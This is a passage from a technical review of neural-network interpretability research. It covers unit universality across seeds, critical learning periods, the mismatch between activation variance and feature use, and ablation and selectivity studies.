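and averaged it over the four models. The mixtures come from randomly rotating a layer's activations. This roughly preserves the layer's information but spreads it over different units, so the subtraction shows how much closer the match is for real units.

Most units in GPT-2 had no close counterpart in a network trained on the same data with another seed. Only 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in the small model. The units that recurred were inactive for most inputs and highly active for a few, and they usually had large weights.

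The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. At the last of their three checkpoints, 5.71% of units passed the threshold of 0.5, but 11.33% passed at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. They also found that more than 80% of the matched units at one checkpoint were still matched at a later one. The first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, so this result provides little evidence about the early period, when chance should matter most according to the theories.

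The comparison between model sizes is less certain. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the best correlation with a random mixture rises with model size, which alone could explain why the medium model has a smaller share of matched units. A baseline that stays the same across sizes would show whether it does.

When a unit in one network has no counterpart in a second, several units in the second network may still represent the feature jointly. *From Plato to Aristotle* discusses similar comparisons of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a layer's activations into many rarely active parts. Autoencoders with different random seeds find only some of the same parts, but the parts that seldom match lie in groups of directions that do recur. The data may therefore determine much of what a layer represents, while the seed may determine how units or parts divide it up.

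### Measuring which of two inputs drives a unit

Chance and training history are two reasons why the final training data might not determine a hidden unit's preference. To study training history, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, temporarily impaired one of the networks' two inputs and then recorded the responses of hidden units.

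The experiment treated the left and right halves of CIFAR-10 photographs as two sensors. Each half went through its own early layers of a ResNet-18, and the network then added the results and processed the sum in shared layers. The two halves are about equally informative in normal training, so a lasting preference for one has to come from the defect or from chance.

To measure how much each sensor affects a unit, Kleinman and colleagues hold the input from sensor B fixed, vary the input from sensor A and calculate the variance of the unit's activation. They call this the source variance for A. They repeat the calculation with the roles exchanged, and then compute

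relative source variance = (variance due to A − variance due to B) / (variance due to A + variance due to B)

The relative source variance is 1 for a unit driven only by sensor A, −1 for one driven only by sensor B, and 0 for one that varies equally with both. For example, if a linear unit outputs 2a + b, where a and b are independent inputs from sensors A and B, each with a variance of 1, then the source variances are 4 and 1, and the relative source variance is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

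Unlike the class selectivity index, this measure does not depend on a unit's general level of activity, but both ignore the size of the response. A unit that barely varies with A and not at all with B scores 1, the same as a unit that varies strongly with A alone. The researchers pool the values over many pairs of images as well as over units, so their histograms are not simple counts of units.

### What remains after the blur is gone

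During the first part of training, Kleinman and colleagues blurred the right half by reducing the 32 × 32 pixel image to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained on normal images for another 180 epochs (passes through the training data). At the end of that training, they measured the units just before the output layer.

In another version, both halves stayed sharp but came from different photographs during the first part of training. During this period, the correct answer was the class of either the left or the right photograph, with equal probability. Each half was still informative by itself, but the two were no longer related.

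| First part of training | Relative source variance after normal training |
|---|---|
| No defect | Mostly around 0 |
| Long period with the right half blurred | Concentrated near −1, meaning the left half only |
| Long period with unrelated halves | Concentrated near −1 and 1, with few units driven by both |

The longer the blur lasted, the more the distribution moved towards these extremes. After a long enough blur, units barely varied with the right half, even though it had been sharp for 180 epochs. In a variant where the researchers randomly hid each half in 10% of cases, they could no longer decode the class from the right half after a long blur. Accuracy fell much less than the change in the units would suggest, because the left half alone is often enough to recognise the object.

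This is strong evidence against explanations based only on the input statistics at the end of training. All the networks trained on the same sharp images for the last 180 epochs. During those epochs, the two halves had the same signal strength, brightness and predictivity in every network, so these properties can't explain why the units in one network responded to both halves and those in another responded to only one.

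The inputs over the whole of training could still explain the preference. Blurring removes fine detail, so a network would be expected to rely on the sharper half at first. Added up over all epochs, there would also be less useful signal on the right. Early epochs count for more because the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, started at 0.075 and fell by 3% per epoch. If the blur lasts for 40 of 220 epochs and the rate falls throughout, the blurred epochs are 18% of the total but account for about 70% of the sum of the learning rates.

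Kleinman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the blur experiment with a constant learning rate of 0.0005. The unit distributions were similar, so the falling schedule is not necessary for the effect. But 0.0005 is very low, about the rate that the falling schedule reaches after 165 epochs, so larger weight changes after the blur might have let the units recover. The network with unrelated halves also became polarised without weight decay, so the shrinking of unused weights can't be the only cause.

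### Why one input's past affects another

Kleinman and colleagues show that in a network without hidden units, removing one sensor does not change how the network learns from the others, if the sensors are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Adding a hidden layer makes learning from one sensor depend on whether the others are present, even when all the units are linear.

Take two sensors and a single output whose correct weights are 3 for the first sensor and 1 for the second. In the network with a hidden layer, the two weights grow together, and the size of their combined contribution at time t is

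a(t) = s × e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

where s is the final size, here √(3² + 1²) or about 3.16, and a₀ is the size at the start. If the first sensor is off, s falls to 1. With a₀ = 0.01, the weight on the second sensor reaches half its final value at these times:

| Network | Both sensors on | First sensor off |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One hidden layer | 0.91 | 2.30 |

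The second sensor's relation to the output is the same in both columns. The network learns this relation faster with the first sensor on because the two sensors share hidden units. The outgoing weights of these units grow sooner, which speeds up learning from both sensors.

The calculation shows how a defect in one input can affect learning from another, but not why the effect would last. In a linear network, the weights eventually reach the same best solution with or without the early defect. According to Kleinman and colleagues, the effect lasts in nonlinear networks because they cannot undo what they learned at first. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds that linear networks with two pathways are most sensitive to defects early in training, and that the effects are larger in deeper networks. Kleinman and colleagues had already found that the lasting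 loss of accuracy in nonlinear convolutional networks also grew with the number of layers.

### Early defects and long ones

In the unit measurements, the defect always comes first and only its length varies, so they can't separate the effect of an early defect from that of a long one. Kleinman and colleagues tested timing in a different network, a transformer that classified human actions from two frames of a video. They created the defect by taking the two frames from unrelated videos for 20 of the 120 training epochs, and they varied when this period began. A defect during the sensitive period reduced final test accuracy by up to 20%. Early defects did the most damage even though they left the most time for recovery, so it is unlikely that the network just ran out of training time. The researchers measured accuracy but did not report unit distributions for the different starting times.

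Changing the training objective greatly reduced this sensitivity. When the network learned to fill in hidden patches of both frames before learning to classify actions, a temporary period of unrelated frames had little effect, whenever it occurred. Filling in a patch of one frame often requires information from the other, so this objective favors units that combine the two. How much training history influences a preference therefore depends on the objective as well as the data.

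The lasting effect of early training images also depends on the learning rate, according to Pawlak's *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025). Pawlak repeated an older experiment with whole images instead of two halves. A ResNet-18 trained first on heavily degraded CIFAR-10 images and then for 160 epochs on clean ones ended with lower accuracy than one trained only on clean images. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, so after 140 epochs of degraded images it would be about 0.0014. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the start of the clean period, the gap in accuracy almost disappeared.

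"Permanent" thus seems too strong a word for the damage to accuracy, at least with a single input. It is unclear whether the units would recover too, because Pawlak did not measure them. In the experiment with two halves, accuracy changed much less than the units did, so a network could regain its accuracy and still ignore the half that had been blurred. Resetting the learning rate in that experiment and calculating the relative source variance again would show directly whether the units recover.

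### Mazes with a first and a second goal

Later work on maze agents measured how much of an agent's preference one can predict from its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then retrained many of them with a different goal. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects each, with 100 trials per pair, and recorded only the agents' choices.

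Preferences from the first stage usually lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross responded much less to the cross shape than an agent trained only on the red cross. The gradient view can explain this, because the response to red already led the agent to the second goal, leaving little error to learn the shape from. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the original yellow-line experiment had seemed to show.

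Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history without any information about its random seed. They compared its average prediction error with that of several alternatives:

| Basis of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
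| All stages in order | 0.151 |
| Feature scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| Object scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The predictions get much worse if the model leaves out the first stage, but only slightly worse if it ignores the order of the stages. Order mattered more when the researchers fitted the model to agents with one stage and used it to predict agents with two. The error was then 0.185 with the order and 0.202 without it. The model that uses the full history achieves 79% to 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that comes from fitting scores to each agent separately. Some of the remaining gap must come from the model's simplifications, so the random seed can account for at most part of it.

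Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they could not measure the effect of the seed. Their result is compatible with the even split between red and green. The agents that learned to reach a yellow line all had the same kind of training and two equally useful channels, so chance determined which one they preferred. Brown and Young deliberately gave their agents many different goals, and chance can explain a smaller share of the variation when training histories differ more.

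## Whether a strong response shows that the network uses the feature

A unit's effect on the next layer is its activation times its outgoing weight, so a weak response can matter as much as a strong one. Researchers who interpret networks still often conclude that the features to which a layer responds most strongly matter most to the network's answers.

Testing whether trained networks contain such mismatches requires features that a network uses equally, so that any difference in response can't reflect a difference in use. Lampinen and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments around this idea.

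### Two features with equal roles

In one experiment, small networks had one output for an easy feature (the value of one input) and another for a hard feature (whether an odd number of four other inputs equal 1). The networks learned to output both features perfectly, but the easy feature explained about ten times as much of the variance in the last hidden layer as the hard one did.

The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. While they were learning the hard feature, the variance explained by the easy one rose again, far beyond its earlier level, although accuracy on the easy feature was already perfect. The extra response corrected no mistakes, but it may have had some use, because more confident correct answers lower the training error.

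Signal strength contributed a little to the gap. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy feature to four inputs to match the number of inputs behind the hard one. With a single copy, the gap was slightly smaller. Deeper networks had larger gaps, while the number of units per layer made little difference.

### Learning order and the many ways to encode a hard feature

The easy feature seems to dominate only partly because the network learns it first. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, because networks learn it first anyway. When training started with the hard feature, the gap between them narrowed, but the easy feature still overtook the hard one soon after training on it began.

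Part of the remaining gap comes from how variance explained treats nonlinear features. A smaller case shows the problem. Suppose a layer of two units has only one job, which is to report whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, equals 1:

| x, y | First unit: x + y | Second unit: max(0, x + y − 1) | Output: first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
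| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit averages 1 whether the right answer is 0 or 1, so a regression on the answer explains none of its variance. The answer explains a third of the second unit's variance, but only 9% of the variance of the two units together, even though the layer does nothing except compute the answer. If the layer only had to output x, one unit that outputs x would be enough, and x would explain all of that unit's variance.

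A network can also compute the same nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps, which produce different activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran another regression, which predicted the activations from the full pattern of the hard feature's inputs. The feature has four binary inputs, so there are 16 possible patterns. This regression captures any function of those inputs, whatever steps the network uses. In the two-unit example, the equivalent regression on the four patterns of x and y would explain 100% of the variance.

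When the networks learned both features together, the full patterns still explained much less variance than the easy feature. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance. Learning order and the variety of possible encodings therefore account for the gap only in combination.

This control counts every response to the four inputs, including responses that contribute nothing to the answer. Even before training, the full patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did. The control shows that the network responds more to the hard feature's inputs than the first regression suggests, but it doesn't show how much of that response the network uses.

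### The same bias in single units

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each of the 64 units in the last hidden layer of one trained network. Most units responded mainly to the easy feature. The units that ended up with the strongest signal about the hard feature were mostly those that had started with the strongest signal about the easy one, and their response to the easy feature grew further as they acquired the signal about the hard one.

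A few units started with at least as much signal about the hard feature's inputs as about the easy feature, and these became somewhat more selective for the hard inputs. Many others responded to inputs irrelevant to both tasks, and training amplified some of those responses. The researchers suggest that this could be due to chance correlations in the training data or simply to the way learning unfolds. Because this analysis covers only one run, the details could differ with another random seed.

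Based on these measurements, a researcher who labels units by their strongest response would label most of the units that carry the hard feature as units for the easy feature. The labels would correctly describe what drives most of the units' variation, but they would leave out a signal that one of the network's two outputs depends on.

In a further comparison over ten seeds, the signal about hard features was also concentrated in fewer units. The researchers had rescaled every unit to the same variance, so overall levels of activity do not explain this difference.

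### Position and number of answers in transformers

The same kind of mismatch appears in small versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. In one task, the network read a string of letters and answered eight questions about different parts of it, such as whether one part matched a given sequence.

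In the last layer of the decoder, features that came earlier in the network's output generally explained more variance than those that came later. The researchers randomised the order of the questions across 128 datasets, so easier early questions can't explain this. The order had little effect in the last layer of the encoder.

The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In a task with English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more of the decoder's variance than whether the noun was singular or plural. Whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more than whether it was in the present or past tense.

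Arithmetic can account for some of this difference. Suppose a feature has K equally common values and the layer represents each value by activations of length d, in directions at right angles to one another. The variance from the feature is then

variance = d² × (1 − 1/K)

A feature with two values would explain a variance of 0.5d², and one with ten values would explain 0.9d². The second is 1.8 times as large, even though the response to each value had the same length.

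### Networks that favoured the harder feature

In image networks, the easiest feature to learn doesn't always explain the most variance in the hidden units' responses. Lampinen and colleagues made pictures of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three. Both designs they tested learned colour first and shape last. Colour explained the most variance in the last convolutional layer of an ordinary convolutional network, as the results for the small networks would suggest, but shape explained the most in a ResNet-18.

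Unlike an ordinary convolutional network, a ResNet has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The researchers suggest that these connections may favour features that extend over a large area, such as shape. But residual connections are not sufficient, since adding them to the small networks with binary inputs did not change the preference for the easy feature.

The preference for shape was also fragile. It weakened when the networks had only two possible answers for each feature instead of ten. When the researchers also added two objects that the networks had to ignore, colour and texture explained more of the layer's variance than shape did. The questions about the first object were the same with and without the added objects, so this change did not come from a change in what the networks had to report.

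The training method can also reverse the gap. Without dropout, every optimiser tested produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature. With the same dropout, plain gradient descent still produced a bias towards the easy feature.

This reversal appeared only after very long training. When networks trained with Adam and dropout had reached 90–95% accuracy on the hard feature, the easy feature still explained more variance. The biases in the transformers also stayed fairly consistent when dropout was used. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect networks trained on complex tasks, where training usually stops earlier, to resemble the stage before the reversal.

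### Changing the activations directly

These results all describe variance, and the network might not use a feature whose signal is weak. Lampinen and colleagues ruled this out for the small networks by adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the last hidden layer. This flipped only the answers about that feature, and the hard feature needed the smaller change.

We would expect this difference in push length from the variance each feature explains. A feature that is present half the time contributes variance D²/4, where D is the distance between the layer's average activations with and without the feature. If the easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the hard one 5%, the easy feature's D is √10, or about 3.2, times as large, so moving the activations from one answer to the other takes a longer push.

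A strong response can still affect what a network learns next. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of trained networks. The new label depended equally on the easy and hard features, and they tested the classifiers on data where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature when both features predicted the label well, but used the two about equally when both predicted it poorly.

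This resembles the signal-strength results, except that the input is a hidden layer's activations. A feature with high variance is a strong input signal for a classifier that has yet to learn its weights. In the original network, the outgoing weights had already adjusted to differences in variance. A feature's variance in a layer may therefore be a better guide to whether later training will use it than to whether the network already does.

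### What an analysis of activations can miss

Lampinen and colleagues note in their 2025 follow-up that many common interpretation methods give more weight to features with more variance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In the 2024 experiments, a network reduced to its first two components still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature moved to later components, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four.

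Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Representational similarity analysis checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks trained only on hard features could even look less similar to each other than to a network trained on easy ones, although the two had learned the same task.

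Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because a method that treated every direction equally would mostly measure directions that have no effect on the answers. The small network computes two outputs from 64 activations, and each output depends on a single weighted sum. At most two directions in the layer can therefore affect the answers, and the other 62 cannot.

The follow-up also describes a case where activations reveal almost nothing. Homomorphic encryption lets a system calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result of each step is also encrypted, so an observer without the key could not read the values used in the calculation. The example proves only that a system can compute with a feature without representing it in an easily readable form. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that networks learn anything like this, and they note that the method is too slow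 for many practical uses.

Interventions help, but a researcher has to choose what to change. If the researcher chooses features using an analysis that favours high variance, the experiment may confirm that a strong feature affects the output but never test a weak one. A large intervention can also hide other causes. If two signals normally contribute to an answer and the researcher changes one enough to decide the answer alone, the other will appear to have no role. The follow-up recommends first describing the network's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking which parts the known features do not explain.

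Later work on larger models supports the distinction but also suggests that response strength is somewhat informative. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses measurements in which the component with less variance had the larger effect on the tested task. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) found a direction in a model, and removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements.

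The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into many parts. The 16 parts whose directions best matched the probe's direction reproduced roughly a third of the effect. When the researchers chose 16 parts by both direction and how active they were, those parts reproduced two thirds. This is consistent with a part's contribution being its activation times its weight, so that neither factor is enough by itself.

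Lampinen and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Fel and colleagues, which found that simpler features tended to be more important to the decisions of ResNets trained on ImageNet. So in ordinary networks, the strongly represented features may often be the important ones. But the equal-use experiments show that researchers need to check whether a feature is important, because they can't infer it from the strength of the response.

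### Switching off selective units

The usual check for single units is ablation. Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity index with the rise in test error after they removed it. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits. In one trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

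A unit's average activity also does not reliably predict how much accuracy the network loses when that unit is removed. *Shannon observables* (2025) removed each unit in turn from ten small digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five units each. The correlation between mean activation and lost accuracy was 0.13 across all units and ranged from −0.20 to 0.29 within layers. However, these networks are a poor test of the general question because most of their units were close to their maximum or minimum output for almost every image, which left little difference in activity to compare.

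*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* shows that removing one unit can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class when removed.

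The largest drop among 365 classes will look substantial partly by chance, so the researchers also removed random mixtures of units. Removing single units hurt performance on particular classes more than removing random mixtures did, so the class-specific effects are not just a result of searching through many classes.

A classifier used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class would be damaged most by removing the unit. It was right 38% of the time for networks it had not seen before. This is far above chance, about 0.3%, but the prediction was still usually wrong. Selectivity therefore gives information about a unit's role but does not determine it.

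Small groups of units can have a much larger effect. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network by how much each one's removal reduced accuracy for a given class. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then measured how well the network separated ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

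| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important units lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. Results for the other classes were similar, and removing each class's 20 most important units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%. This is strong evidence that the network uses these units. But the researchers selected them by their effect on accuracy, so the experiment does not show that removing the most strongly responding units would have lowered accuracy as much.

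Bau and colleagues also switched units on in a network that generates pictures of churches. Activating 20 units associated with doors added a door where a building had a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, and the doors differed from place to place. The effect of a unit's response depends on how other units respond, so a single measure of each unit's importance is always an approximation.

### Why ablation studies disagree

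The choice between overall accuracy and accuracy on each class explains some of the disagreement, and redundancy explains more. Suppose two units each output 1 when a feature is present, and the network detects the feature if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the network still detects the feature until both are removed.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing some pairs of units from a small network trained on handwritten digits did more damage than the two separate removals added together. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar result in a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, where removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but removing them cumulatively suggested that it was beneficial.

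The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its output. A unit that outputs 5 for every input carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero changes the sum that reaches the next layer. Fixing each unit at its mean activation avoids this problem in principle, but it did more damage than zeroing when Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit often outputs exactly zero but may rarely output its mean.

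The effect of removing selective units could also depend on what they are selective for. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation impaired classification more than removing less selective units. Most ablation studies of selectivity have measured selectivity for classes, so their results may not hold for simpler features.

### Why ablation does not explain a preference

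*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates the question of what makes a unit active from the question of what its activation causes. Ablation tests the unit's role in the network, but it doesn't show how training produced the unit's response.

If two networks are otherwise the same, switching off a unit for red will do the same damage in both, regardless of why each unit learned to respond to red. In one network, red may have had the strongest signal in the training images. In the other, red and green may have been equally strong, and the unit's random starting weights favoured red. A unit can also keep responding to a feature after losing its role in the network, as seven of the eight units did in Wang's example.

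### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. Their image classifiers learned to minimise

classification error − α × mean selectivity

where mean selectivity is the average of the class selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. The networks could therefore learn to work with a different level of selectivity from the start.

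| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No effect |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 5 | 0.5 points lower |
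| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | About 1 point lower |

When the researchers rewarded selectivity instead, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward they tried, and it dropped to about 25% at the largest. Units that were inactive for most images could not explain the loss, because most units were still active for at least 80% of the images after accuracy had begun to fall.

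Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. A network trained with a penalty on single-unit selectivity could still spread the same selectivity over combinations of units, so they searched for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity. The maximum fell as the penalty increased, which shows that the networks had not moved all their selectivity into such combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same whatever the penalty, so the classes remained easy to separate there by combining units.

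A network could also reduce the penalty by adding a constant to its units' activations, which lowers the index. The shift in batch normalization makes this easy. Leavitt and Morcos report that a different measure of selectivity also fell, which counts against this explanation if that measure ignores a unit's general level of activity. Comparing mean activations with and without the penalty would show how much of the drop in the index came from added constants.

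The results are compatible with the damage that Bau and colleagues caused by removing 20 units, because a network trained without a penalty can depend on selective units even if another network can learn the same task with much less selectivity. The penalty experiment rules out the stronger claim that units become selective because the task requires it, at least for these networks and at the levels of selectivity that ordinary training produces.

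*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that suppressing selectivity early in training impairs learning, which is harder to reconcile with the experiment. The amount of suppression may partly explain the discrepancy. In the ResNet-18, a moderate penalty on selectivity throughout training raised accuracy, but accuracy fell below its normal level once the penalty pushed mean selectivity under about 0.10.
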